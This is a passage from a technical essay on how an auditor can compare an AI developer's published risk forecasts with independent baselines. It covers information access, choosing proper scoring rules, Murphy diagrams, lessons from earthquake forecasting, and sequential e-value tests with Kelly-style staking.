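The average score over the three resolved questions is about 0.26, slightly worse than 0.25, so a developer could have beaten this baseline by forecasting 50% on every question. Three questions are little evidence of the group's ability, however.

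Biology provides a sharper comparison of expected and actual dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study of 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Most expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. The participants may also have misjudged the models that already existed, because SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* found that a model Google released in February 2024 could already beat the median expert virologist.

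That mistake also affects the forecast of harm. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the top team. By those estimates, a forecast that relied on the later date could be five times too low.

Forecasters can also overestimate, particularly when predicting what people will manage to do with AI. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters about a trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with access to language models to complete all three core tasks. Superforecasters predicted 16%, and virologists 40%. Only 5.2% completed them, compared with 6.6% of those who had the internet alone.

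An expert panel might therefore be too easy to beat on capability questions for a developer that expects rapid progress, and on harm questions for a developer that plays down danger. The auditor should report results for the two kinds of question separately, since a good overall average could come from the panel's weakness on either kind.

### What each side is allowed to know

A developer has usually tested its model before anyone outside has seen it. Suppose the question is whether the model will score at least 60% on a test, and the developer has already run the test and got 63%. The developer forecasts 99%, and the baseline, working from public sources, forecasts 50%. The developer then beats the baseline by almost 0.25 because it already knew the result.

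Whether that should count depends on what the audit is for. Someone who only wants to know whose probabilities to rely on can count it, because a forecast based on private results is still more accurate. But testing whether the developer reasons well about risk requires a baseline that has seen the same results. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes a way to build one, in which a government agency or other outside body would run AI forecasters in a secure environment with read-only access to developers' code, training runs and research notes. Only the probabilities and sealed explanations for regulators would leave that environment. Abaluck wants these forecasts to trigger regulation, and would first test them against outside forecasters on frequent events such as release dates and test scores.

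With both a public baseline and an informed one, the auditor can split the developer's lead into two parts. Writing S for the average score,

S(public) − S(developer) = [S(public) − S(informed)] + [S(informed) − S(developer)].

If the average scores are 0.20 for the public baseline, 0.12 for the informed baseline and 0.13 for the developer, where lower is better, the developer's published probabilities would be more useful than the public baseline's, with a score 0.07 better. But access to the developer's private information improved the baseline's score by 0.08, so an outsider with the same files would have done slightly better than the developer. This reading assumes that the developer handed over everything relevant, which somebody would have to check.

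A loss to the public baseline is easier to interpret. If a developer with private test results scores clearly worse than language models searching the web, it is either using its information badly or not stating what it believes.

The baseline should not see the developer's forecast. Dominus reports that ForecastBench's own models answered the same market questions with and without the market price. On a scale where always answering 50% earns 50 points, they scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. A baseline that saw the developer's probability would probably move towards it in the same way. If it copied the probability exactly, the two would always score the same, and the developer could never beat the baseline.

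Stopping the developer from seeing the baseline's forecast is harder, because the developer can run the same public models on the same question. It could then copy the baseline's forecast where it had nothing to add and change it elsewhere. A win would still show that the changes improved the forecasts on average, but not that the developer could have produced the copied forecasts on its own.

### Settling the baseline before the period starts

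For the three questions about Anthropic, a sensible main baseline would be an ensemble of language models given public information, including past incident counts and the trend in test scores. The models would then have the evidence that the simpler baselines use, but they might not use it well. The auditor could first test them on a few months of new questions to see whether they still underestimate progress.

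The auditor should leave the audited developer's own models out of the baseline. AIRO's launch ensemble had two models from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, so an audit of either company using that ensemble would take half of its baseline forecasts from the company's own models.

Before the period begins, the auditor should publish the instructions, the search tools and the method of combining forecasts, along with either the names of the models or a rule for selecting them. A selection rule is better for a long audit because companies withdraw old models and release stronger ones. The auditor must not choose the baseline with hindsight, since picking a model that had done well or badly would bias the comparison against or toward the developer. In an analysis of ForecastBench, Abaluck separates the model that turned out best from the one that would have been chosen from earlier results, because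 the winner in any one period is partly lucky. An auditor who wants several baselines should name one as the main comparison in advance and report the results for all of them. The choice of baseline does not settle which side has the burden of proof.

The developer and the baseline forecaster should lock their forecasts on the same day, if possible. On 3,175 ForecastBench questions, Dominus found that the market price had a Brier score of 0.0767 on the day forecasts were due, better than the 0.0843 for the price ten days earlier. The difference of 0.0076 is more than two-fifths of the 0.0173 by which superforecasters beat the market on their own 57 resolved questions, so a developer that submits ten days after the baseline could gain a substantial lead from the delay alone.

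## Choosing the scoring rule

Even when the questions and the baseline are fixed, the choice of scoring rule can determine whether the developer or the baseline scores better, because different proper scoring rules can rank the same two imperfect forecasters differently.

Suppose the developer gives a 0.5% chance of an incident on each of 200 similar questions, and the baseline gives 5%. Incidents happen on five, or 2.5%.

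| | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (0.5%) | 0.0248 | 0.137 |
| Baseline (5%) | 0.0250 | 0.125 |

The developer scores slightly better than the baseline under the Brier score but worse under the logarithmic score. If the true probability is 2.5%, the developer's forecast is 2 percentage points too low and the baseline's is 2.5 points too high, so the developer is closer in absolute terms. The baseline is closer in relative terms, because its forecast is twice the true probability and the developer's is one fifth of it. The Brier score depends on absolute errors, while the logarithmic score depends largely on relative errors when probabilities are small.

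Two scoring rules can also rank real forecasters differently. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compares forecasts of whether a solar flare would occur the next day. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a Brier score of 0.184, better than Trinity College Dublin's 0.193. But Trinity's logarithmic score was 0.587, while the Korean agency's was infinite because it had given zero probability to an outcome that then occurred.

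### Scores as the cost of decisions

The disagreement is easier to understand from the point of view of someone who acts on the forecasts. Say a hospital can pay $20,000 for a precaution that would prevent a $1 million loss from a cyberattack. Paying makes sense if the probability of an attack is above 2%. If the hospital pays and no attack comes, it loses $20,000 more than it would have with hindsight. If it doesn't pay and an attack comes, it loses $980,000 more.

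Dividing these amounts by $1 million gives the elementary score for a threshold of 2%. For a forecast p and any threshold θ, the elementary score is

- θ if p > θ and y = 0 (a needless precaution),
- 1 − θ if p ≤ θ and y = 1 (a missed event),
- 0 otherwise.

The threshold is the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it prevents. Each elementary score is proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on which side of the threshold the forecast falls. The hospital would pay for the precaution at a forecast of either 3% or 90%, so both forecasts get the same elementary score.

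Under mild technical conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted mixture of elementary scores:

S(p, y) = ∫₀¹ S_θ(p, y) w(θ) dθ.

Henzi and Ziegel trace this result to work by Schervish in 1989. The function w(θ) is the weight the score places on the decisions of people with threshold θ. The Brier score has w(θ) = 2 everywhere. If the event does not happen, a forecast of p incurs a loss of θ at every threshold below p, and the integral of 2θ from 0 to p is p², which is the Brier score. The logarithmic score has w(θ) = 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which is 4 at a threshold of 50% and about 1,000 at a threshold of 0.1%. An auditor who picks the logarithmic score therefore gives far more weight to people who would act on small risks.

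Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, recommend plotting each forecaster's average elementary score against the threshold. They call the plot a Murphy diagram, and a lower curve is better. For the 200 questions above, the two curves pass through these points:

| Threshold | Developer | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| 1% | 0.0248 | 0.0098 |
| 2.5% | 0.0244 | 0.0244 |
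| 4% | 0.0240 | 0.0390 |
| 10% | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |

The curves coincide at thresholds below 0.5% and above 5%, because both forecasts lead to the same decision there. In between, the baseline is better for people with cheap precautions (thresholds below 2.5%), and the developer is better for people with more expensive ones. The average Brier score is twice the area under a curve. Dimitriadis and colleagues double the elementary scores so that the area equals the Brier score. An auditor comparing plots from different software should therefore check whether the scores have been doubled.

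For the solar flares, Trinity's curve was lower up to a threshold of about 30%, and the Korean agency's was lower above 50%. A third forecast, from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, beat the Korean one at every threshold, so nobody had a reason to prefer the Korean forecast. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) marks two decision thresholds, 9.5% and 29.5%, with vertical lines on its Murphy diagrams for thunderstorm forecasts. An auditor could ask regulators and insurers at what probability they would act and mark those thresholds the same way.

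### Break-even probabilities and dominance

On a single question with d below b, the two forecasts lead to different decisions only at thresholds between d and b. There, someone who relies on the baseline takes the precaution and someone who relies on the developer does not. The first person wastes θ with probability 1 − π, and the second loses 1 − θ with probability π. The expected score gap at that threshold is therefore

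(1 − π)θ − π(1 − θ) = θ − π.

So the developer's forecast is better for people whose threshold is above the true probability, and the baseline's is better for those whose threshold is below it. For any proper score, the expected gap is the integral of (θ − π)w(θ) from d to b. The gap is zero when π equals the break-even probability, which is the average of the thresholds between d and b, weighted by w.

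The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so its break-even probability is the midpoint, (b + d)/2. Expanding the earlier formula for the expected gap gives the same answer. For the logarithmic score, Henzi and Ziegel's table gives

ln[(1 − d)/(1 − b)] / ln[b(1 − d)/(d(1 − b))].

At small probabilities, the break-even probability for the logarithmic score is roughly (b − d)/ln(b/d). This is always below the midpoint of the two forecasts, which is the break-even for the Brier score, so a developer with the lower forecast needs a lower true probability to win under the logarithmic score. In the example with 200 questions, the break-even probability is 2.75% for the Brier score and 1.97% for the logarithmic score. The scores disagreed because the observed rate of 2.5% lies between them.

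One forecast dominates another under a given score if its expected score is at least as good. It dominates under all scores if this holds for every proper score, or equivalently at every threshold. For a question with d = 2% and b = 5%, the conditions are:

| | Brier score | Logarithmic score | All proper scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer dominates if π is at most | 3.5% | 3.3% | 2% |
| Baseline dominates if π is at least | 3.5% | 3.3% | 5% |

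If the true probability is 3%, neither forecast dominates under all scores, and which one is better depends on who is using it. Over a whole record, a developer whose Murphy curve is never above the baseline's does at least as well on average under every proper score. This result can still be luck, and Henzi and Ziegel's e-values, constructed in the next section, can be used to test either kind of dominance.

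Ehm and colleagues cite a theorem that if one forecaster knows everything another knows and more, and both make ideal use of what they know, the better-informed one is at least as good under every proper score. They add that real forecasts are hardly ever ideal. The theorem may therefore not apply to a developer, even one with private test results.

### Very small probabilities

For severe harms, a developer might say 0.01% where the baseline says 1%. These forecasts differ by a factor of 100, and they score as follows:

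| | No event | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's Brier score | 0.00000001 | 0.9998 |
| Baseline's Brier score | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |
| Score gap (Brier) | +0.0001 | −0.0197 |
| Developer's logarithmic score | 0.0001 | 9.21 |
| Baseline's logarithmic score | 0.0101 | 4.61 |
| Score gap (logarithmic) | +0.00995 | −4.61 |

The Brier score barely separates the two harm forecasts. Suppose the audit also includes a capability question on which the developer says 60%, the baseline says 50% and the true probability is 60%. The developer's expected Brier gap is 0.01 on that question, but only 0.000098 on the harm question if the true risk of harm is 0.01%. One ordinary capability question then counts for as much as about 100 harm questions, so a reader could learn almost nothing about harm from an average over both kinds. Under the logarithmic score, the capability question counts for about two harm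 questions.

The logarithmic score also penalizes the developer much more heavily when an event occurs. One event cancels the developer's gains from about 463 questions without one, compared with 197 under the Brier score. The developer and the baseline therefore have equal expected scores when the true risk is 0.22% under the logarithmic score and 0.51% under the Brier score. If the true risk is 0.3%, a developer that understated it thirtyfold would have a better expected Brier score than a baseline that overstated it about threefold. I would not want that result in an audit of catastrophic risks, and the logarithmic score reverses it.

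Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) show in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* that a forecast of exactly zero has a better expected Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true probability. A developer that called an incident impossible would therefore beat a baseline of 1% on average if the true risk were 0.4%. Under the logarithmic score, the developer's expected loss would be infinite. Serafini and colleagues suggest the logarithmic score where overconfidence could put lives at risk, and consider the Brier score suitable where overconfidence is less dangerous.

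The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, thought it unacceptable that the logarithmic score implies that "small differences between small probabilities should be taken very seriously", and that it gives an infinite penalty when an event forecast at zero happens. The first objection is weak when the harm is large. For a $1 billion loss, a probability of 1% means an expected loss of $10 million, while 0.01% means $100,000. The second objection is more serious, since a single forecast of zero could decide an audit of several hundred questions.

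The auditor can cap the loss under the logarithmic score by accepting only forecasts between, say, 0.01% and 99.99%. The score remains proper within that range, and a forecaster who believes the risk is lower does best by stating 0.01%. The largest possible loss on a question is then 9.21, compared with 13.8 for a floor of one in a million. Because the floor changes the largest possible loss, the auditor has to set it before anyone submits a forecast.

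Waghmare and Ziegel warn that no proper score can assess the tail of a forecast distribution for an amount, such as the total damage from AI incidents in a year. This is because a distribution with a different tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution.

### What seismologists learned

Seismologists have faced these problems for years. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, an international project, collects forecasts and compares them with the earthquakes that follow. Most of its forecasts are for small areas where an earthquake is very unlikely.

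Some of its experiments used a method called the parimutuel gambling score. Each forecaster stakes one unit, divided between "earthquake" and "no earthquake" according to its probabilities, and the forecasters share the pot in proportion to what they staked on the actual outcome. Here a higher score is better. If p̄ is the average of all the forecasts, a forecaster who states p has an expected profit of

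(p − p̄)(π − p̄) / (p̄(1 − p̄)).

When the average forecast is too high, anyone who forecasts below the average expects a profit, and forecasting below the true probability can increase that profit. Serafini and colleagues proved that the score is proper when two forecasters compete directly but improper with three or more.

Even the two-player version can produce the wrong ranking if an evaluator compares several forecasters with the same reference, one at a time, and ranks them by profit. If the true probability is 0.1% and the reference forecast is 0.4%, a perfect forecast has an expected profit of 0.0009, while a forecast of zero has an expected profit of 0.0010. An auditor who ranked several AI developers against one baseline in this way could therefore rank first the developer that gave the risk a probability of zero.

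Serafini and colleagues also calculated how often an evaluator would reach the wrong conclusion. They took 10,000 areas with a true probability of 0.1% and compared the correct forecast with one a third as large. With the gambling score and a reference of 0.5%, the evaluator would choose the wrong forecast 33% of the time and almost never the right one. The evaluator would choose the right forecast 21% of the time with the Brier score and 30% with the logarithmic score, and the wrong one only 0.05% of the time with either. In the remaining cases, the data would be inconclusive.

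The choice between proper scores still matters because they can rank the same forecasters differently. In *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts*, Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues (2024) compared five models that forecast the number of earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more in each of 8,993 areas of Italy over the following week. One model was best under squared error, the Brier score's counterpart for counts. Another was best under the Poisson score, which resembles the logarithmic score, but its lead over the first model was small enough to be due to chance.

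Brehmer and colleagues consider the Poisson score more relevant because people take precautions against damaging earthquakes even at very small probabilities, and the Poisson score gives the most weight to thresholds in that range. The same argument applies to severe harms from AI. Brehmer and colleagues also draw the Murphy diagram with a logarithmic axis, because on a linear axis all thresholds below 1% would occupy a hundredth of the width.

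### Why the auditor can't score only the disasters

In 2009 an earthquake in the Italian city of L'Aquila killed 309 people. A court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter in 2012, and Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists three years later. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that judging forecasts only after a catastrophe discredits good ones and makes always predicting disaster a worthwhile strategy.

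One simulation compared a perfect forecaster with an "extremist" whose forecasts were always much too high. Over all outcomes, the perfect forecaster had a logarithmic score of 1.22 and the extremist had 5.90, where lower is better. On the highest 5% of outcomes alone, the extremist scored better, with 1.88 against the perfect forecaster's 2.30.

When a yes-or-no event happens, the forecaster who gave it the higher probability gets the better score, whatever the true risk was. If the baseline's probabilities are always higher than the developer's, an auditor who scores only the disasters will always favor the baseline. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that this gives forecasters an incentive to exaggerate the risk, because nobody checks the forecast unless the disaster occurs. Scoring only the models that caused no incidents would instead favor the forecaster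 who gave the lower probabilities.

Giving disasters extra weight doesn't work either. If the auditor multiplies the score by 10 whenever the event happens, a forecaster who believes in a 2% risk gets the best expected score by stating

(10 × 0.02) / (10 × 0.02 + 0.98) = 17%.

Henzi and Ziegel do, however, allow the auditor to select questions by any condition that depends only on what was known when the forecasts were made. The auditor could score only questions about cyberattacks, only models that had already passed a capability test, or only questions to which the baseline gave at least 1%. The auditor should fix the condition in advance, because if they try several and report only the most striking result, that result may be due to luck.

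An auditor who cares most about small risks can also use w(θ) to put more weight on low decision thresholds, and the score stays proper. This may not make the better forecaster easier to identify. In several simulations, Lerch and colleagues found that tests using the ordinary logarithmic score detected the better forecast at least as well as tests using specially weighted scores. They explain this partly by the classical result that, if one of two forecasts is exactly right, the most powerful test uses the ratio of the probabilities the two gave to the full sequence of outcomes. The sum of the differences in logarithmic score is the logarithm of that ratio.

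### A score for each purpose

| Purpose | Recommended score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing forecasts of rare, severe harms | Logarithmic, with a floor on forecasts | One event can outweigh hundreds of questions without one, and the floor affects by how much |
| Comparing forecasts of capabilities or company decisions | Brier | Differences between very small probabilities hardly count |
| Advising someone who acts at a known probability | Elementary score at that threshold | Forecasts on the same side of the threshold score the same |
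| Showing that one forecaster is better for everyone | Murphy diagram and dominance under all scores | Often there is no overall winner |

For the three questions about Anthropic, this means using the Brier score for the sabotage test and the company's risk rating, and the logarithmic score for the million-dollar incident. The two scores are on different scales, which is another reason to report the harm questions separately from the others.

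Waghmare and Ziegel note that the Good Judgment Open tournament uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. The auditor can publish both, but should name the main score for each kind of question before the forecasts are locked. Otherwise, if the two scores favor different forecasters, as on the 200 questions above, the developer could cite one and the baseline's supporters the other, and both would be quoting a proper score correctly.

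## Building an e-value and accumulating it over time

Once the auditor has fixed the questions, the baseline and the score, each outcome produces a score gap. An e-value combines these gaps into a running measure of the evidence that the developer is the better forecaster, and it is easiest to understand as the payoff of a bet.

### The bet and its error rate

*Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) describes a contract between Forecaster, who believes the null hypothesis, and Skeptic, who doubts it. Skeptic pays $1 and gets back an amount that depends on the outcome and is never negative. Forecaster will accept the contract if the expected payment under the null hypothesis is at most $1. A payment that meets these conditions is an e-value. In an audit, the null hypothesis is that the baseline is at least as good as the developer, and the auditor takes Skeptic's side. The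 auditor's bets are fair or unfavourable if the null hypothesis is true, so if the auditor turns $1 into $20, either the auditor was lucky or the null hypothesis is false.

Markov's inequality limits how often luck can do this. Suppose the null hypothesis is true and the payoff is at least $20 with a probability above 5%. Since the payoff is never negative, its expected value would be more than 20 × 0.05 = 1, which contradicts the definition. So for any error rate α,

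P(e ≥ 1/α) ≤ α.

If the null hypothesis is true, an auditor who rejects it when the e-value is 20 or more has at most a 5% chance of making that error. Raising the threshold to 100 lowers the limit to 1%.

It follows that 1/e is a valid p-value, but 1/p is not generally a valid e-value, so a p-value of 0.05 is weaker evidence than an e-value of 20. Ramdas and Wang explain this with another set of bets. For each number r between 0 and 1, there is a contract that costs $1 and pays 1/r dollars if the p-value is r or less. If the p-value is 0.05, the best contract would have paid $20, but Skeptic could not have known which one that was before seeing the p-value.

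### The e-value for one question

Henzi and Ziegel give this e-value for a single question:

e = 1 + λ × [S(b, y) − S(d, y)] / L.

The term in square brackets is the score gap. L is the largest possible loss, which is the size of the gap when the outcome goes against the developer. The auditor chooses λ, the share of their money to bet, which is above 0 and at most 1. An outcome that goes against the developer multiplies the auditor's money by 1 − λ. If the two forecasts are equal, there is nothing to bet on, so the auditor sets e to 1.

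The e-value can't be negative, because the gap is never below −L and λ is never above 1. Its expected value is 1 + λ × (expected gap)/L, which is at most 1 exactly when the expected gap is zero or negative, meaning the baseline is at least as good.

Henzi and Ziegel also prove that no other formula gives an e-value whose expected value exceeds 1 whenever the developer is better and never otherwise. An e-value for a yes-or-no question has one value for each outcome, so its expected value is a straight line when plotted against the true probability π. To meet the condition, the line has to pass through 1 at the break-even probability, so only its slope can vary, and λ determines the slope.

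Suppose the baseline forecast is 30%, the developer's is 10%, and the auditor uses the Brier score. If the event does not happen, the gap is 0.09 − 0.01 = +0.08. If it happens, the gap is 0.49 − 0.81 = −0.32, so L is 0.32. The e-value is then 1 + 0.25λ if the event does not happen and 1 − λ if it does. The break-even probability is 0.20, halfway between the forecasts. If the auditor bets as though the developer's 10% were correct, λ should be 0.5, as explained below. That makes the e-value 1.125 if the event does not happen and 0.5 if it does.

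| True probability | Better expected Brier score | Expected e-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Developer | 0.90 × 1.125 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 1.0625 |
| 0.20 | Neither | 0.80 × 1.125 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 1 |
| 0.30 | Baseline | 0.70 × 1.125 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.9375 |

The bet is fair at the break-even probability, but if the baseline's 30% is correct, the auditor loses an average of 6.25 cents per dollar bet.

The auditor has to set λ before learning the outcome. An auditor who waited could choose λ = 1 whenever the event did not happen, for a payoff of 1.25, and λ = 0 whenever it did, for a payoff of 1. Even if the baseline's probability of 0.30 were exactly right, the expected payoff would be 0.7 × 1.25 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.175. The auditor's money would never go down, and it would pass $20 after 14 questions without an event, however many events happened in between.

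### Multiplying over questions

To combine questions, the auditor bets all the money from one question on the next, so the e-values multiply. Here are four questions in a row, with the auditor betting on the developer's number each time:

| Baseline | Developer | Event? | E-value | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | no | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| 50% | 60% | yes | 1.091 | 1.227 |
| 30% | 10% | yes | 0.500 | 0.614 |
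| 5% | 2% | no | 1.016 | 0.623 |

The developer gave the higher probability on the second question, so the bet was that the event would happen. The fourth question hardly changes the total, because an outcome that both forecasters expected is little evidence for either.

The product is an e-value for what we can call the always-null: on every single question, given what was known when the forecasts were locked, the baseline's expected score is at least as good as the developer's. Write eₜ for the e-value of question t and Mₜ for the product of the first t of them. When both sides lock their forecasts for question t, the auditor already knows Mₜ₋₁ and has set λ. The only unknown is the outcome, so

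E[Mₜ | past] = Mₜ₋₁ × E[eₜ | past] ≤ Mₜ₋₁.

The inequality holds because, under the always-null, each e-value has an expected value of at most 1 whatever happened before. The auditor's money therefore never grows on average, and since it starts at 1, its expected value after any number of questions is at most 1. Statisticians call such a process a non-negative supermartingale.

This argument does not require the questions to be independent or equally risky. One cyberattack may make the next more likely, and the developer's forecasts may improve or deteriorate. The earlier p-value of 4.8% for 85 questions relied on independent events with the same true probability, an assumption that an auditor of AI incidents could hardly defend. The argument does assume that each question resolves before the forecasts for the next one are locked. If outcomes arrive later than that, the e-values must be combined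 in a different way.

The auditor may also stop at any time. Suppose the auditor decides to stop betting as soon as the money reaches $20. Stopping amounts to setting λ to 0 from then on, which makes every later e-value equal to 1. This is a permitted way of betting, since the decision depends only on past outcomes, so the expected final amount is still at most 1. By Markov's inequality, the probability of finishing with $20 or more is at most 5%. But the auditor finishes with that much exactly when the product reached 20 at some point, so

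P(Mₜ ≥ 1/α at any time t) ≤ α.

This is Ville's inequality, which *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) traces to Ville's 1939 work. It holds however many times the auditor checks the product, unlike the repeated p-value tests that Pocock studied. Once the product has reached 20, the auditor can reject the always-null even if later outcomes lower it, though readers would also want to know the current value.

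Ramdas and Wang illustrate the difference with a scientist who is given the results of eight coin tosses: two heads, a tail and then five heads. If the plan was to toss eight times, the p-value for a fair coin is 0.035. If the plan was to stop after five heads in a row, it is 0.078. A scientist who doesn't know the plan can't compute a p-value. Someone who had decided in advance to bet on a 75% chance of heads would have an e-value of 8.5 under either plan. But the e-value requires every toss from the beginning, so it doesn't protect against someone leaving out tails.

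Henzi and Ziegel acknowledge that the always-null is a strong hypothesis, since it is false if the developer had the better expected score on even one question. They recommend the test for comparing a new method with an established benchmark. Rejection then means that the new method is better in at least some situations, which they call "a minimal requirement". It does not show that a developer is better on average. To look for situations where the developer is better, the auditor can select questions by a condition fixed in advance, as described earlier, and set the e-value of every other question to 1.

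### How much to stake

Every λ chosen in advance gives a valid test, but some choices accumulate evidence much faster than others. It is usually easier to choose an alternative probability η, the auditor's guess at the true probability if the developer is better, and let that determine the stake. Write κ for the break-even probability. Henzi and Ziegel show that the best e-value for a given η is

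- η/κ if the event happens,
- (1 − η)/(1 − κ) if it does not.

The e-value is the probability of the outcome under the auditor's guess divided by its probability at the edge of the null hypothesis. In the example, the edge κ is 0.20 and the guess η is the developer's 0.10, so the e-value is 0.10/0.20 = 0.5 if the event happens and 0.90/0.80 = 1.125 if it doesn't. The guess has to be on the developer's side of the break-even probability κ, but it doesn't have to equal the developer's number.

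"Best" here means having the highest expected logarithm if η is the true probability. Henzi and Ziegel call such an e-value growth-rate optimal, and gamblers call the strategy Kelly betting. The logarithm matters because the e-values are multiplied together, so the product after n questions is the exponential of n times their average logarithm. If an auditor maximised the expected e-value instead, the product would eventually fall to zero. The table shows this for b = 0.30 and d = 0.10 when the developer's 10% is correct and exactly 10 events happen in 100 questions.

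| Stake λ | Alternative η | E-value, no event | E-value, event | Expected e-value | Product after 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 1.0625 | 0.75 | 1.031 | 13.2 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.125 | 0.50 | 1.063 | 39.2 |
| 0.75 | 0.05 | 1.1875 | 0.25 | 1.094 | 5.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.02 | 1.225 | 0.10 | 1.113 | 0.009 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.125 | 0 |

The expected e-value is highest for λ = 1, but that auditor loses everything at the first event and can never win it back.

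Betting on the developer's probability is optimal only if that probability is correct. If the true probability is 15%, the developer is still the better forecaster, but an auditor who starts with $1 and bets on the developer's 10% ends with $0.68 if 15 events happen in 100 questions. An auditor who bets on 15% ends with $2.31.

*E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) compares choosing the stake to choosing the expected effect size when planning a trial. A wrong guess reduces the evidence the auditor gathers but doesn't raise the error rate. An auditor who can only name a range of alternatives can maximise the worst-case growth rate over that range. *Adaptive clinical trials based on design-optimal e-values with automatic curtailment* (2026) applies this criterion to trials with yes-or-no outcomes, where it means betting on the boundary of the range. In the example, an auditor who only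 cared about detecting a true probability of 15% or less would bet on 15%.

Another option is to split the first dollar between several alternatives, let each part grow separately and add up the results. This works because an average of e-values is also an e-value. For the same pair of forecasts, the products after 100 questions are:

| Alternative | 10 events | 15 events | 20 events |
|---|---|---|---|
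| 0.10 | 39.2 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| 0.15 | 13.2 | 2.31 | 0.41 |
| Half the money on each | 26.2 | 1.50 | 0.21 |

If the auditor averages the e-values from two alternatives, the result is always at least half the larger one. Reporting only the larger one would be another use of hindsight, and Ville's inequality would no longer apply.

The auditor can also use earlier outcomes to choose λ, which may depend on anything known before the next question resolves. Ramdas and Wang tried several strategies on 500 simulated observations from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.3, testing the null hypothesis that the mean was zero. Evidence accumulated slowly when they bet on a mean of 0.1 throughout or on a random mean each time. When they estimated the mean from the earlier observations, or split the money across a grid of means, evidence eventually grew at the same rate as when they bet on the true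 mean.

None of these strategies maximises the chance of reaching 20 by a particular date. An auditor who wanted that would choose an all-or-nothing bet, such as the p-value test from the start of the audit. With the developer at 2% and the baseline at 5%, an auditor who stakes everything each time has $20.66 after 85 questions without an event, and nothing if an event occurs. This is equivalent to rejecting only when none of the 85 events happens. An auditor who bet on the developer's 2% would have only $3.71 after 85 such questions, but would lose 43% of the money if an event occurred, rather than all of it, and could continue the audit.

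### Testing all scores at once

An auditor may also want to test whether the baseline dominates under all proper scores. The boundary of the null hypothesis is then the baseline's forecast, b, instead of the break-even probability. The growth-optimal e-value becomes η/b if the event happens and (1 − η)/(1 − b) if it does not. If the auditor sets η to the developer's probability, this e-value is the likelihood ratio of the two forecasts, which is the probability the developer gave to what happened divided by the probability the baseline gave to it.

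When the baseline forecasts 30% and the developer forecasts 10%, the likelihood ratio is 1.286 if the event doesn't happen and 0.333 if it does. After 100 such questions with 10 events, the product is over 110,000, compared with 39.2 under the Brier score. The evidence is much stronger because the null hypothesis here, that the baseline's forecast is better for everyone whatever their decision threshold, is much easier to refute. If the true probability is 25%, for example, this hypothesis is false even though the baseline has the better expected Brier score. Rejecting it shows only that at some decision threshold, on some question, people would do better with the developer's forecast.

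The difference between the two tests matters most for severe harms. For these, the auditor may want to reverse the roles, taking as the null hypothesis that the developer is at least as good as the baseline and betting on the baseline's probability. Suppose the developer gives a harm a probability of 0.01%, the baseline gives it 1%, and the harm happens.

| Null hypothesis: the developer is at least as good under | Highest true probability it allows | E-value, event | E-value, no event |
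|---|---|---|---|
| All proper scores | 0.01% | 100 | 0.990 |
| The logarithmic score | 0.216% | 4.64 | 0.992 |
| The Brier score | 0.505% | 1.98 | 0.995 |

One event is enough to reject the first hypothesis, even at an error rate of 1%, but it barely counts against the third. If the developer is better for everyone, the true probability is at most 0.01%, and fair odds against the event are 9,999 to 1. The auditor stakes about 1% of the money at those odds and ends up with 100 times as much. Under the Brier score, the limit is 0.505% and fair odds are only 197 to 1, so the auditor stakes about 0.5% of the money and roughly doubles it.

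Both results are correct. If an event happens after the developer gave it a probability of 0.01%, that is strong evidence against the developer's figure. It is only weak evidence that the true probability is closer to 1% than to 0.01%, which is what the Brier score tests, because an event with a probability of 0.5% is only twice as likely as one with a probability of 0.25%. The auditor should report the hypothesis along with the e-value, since readers would take a headline of "100 to 1 against the developer" to mean much more than the Brier test supports.

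### Simulations

In Henzi and Ziegel's main simulation, both forecasts are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the true probability lies somewhere between them. When the true probability is exactly halfway, the two forecasters have the same expected Brier score. In that case, a t-test at the 5% level with 600 outcomes and interim looks after 150, 300 and 450 rejected the null hypothesis 12% of the time. The excess over 5% depends on the number of looks, so a larger sample would not have reduced it.

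The e-values kept their error rate whether or not the evaluator stopped early. Stopping as soon as the product reached 20 always gave more power (a higher chance of detecting the better forecaster) than waiting for all the outcomes. Betting on the better forecaster's probability gave clearly less power than betting on a probability between it and the break-even probability. Near the edge of the null hypothesis, betting on an in-between probability also did better than betting on the true one, because the true probability gives the fastest long-run growth but not necessarily the best chance of reaching 20 within 600 outcomes.

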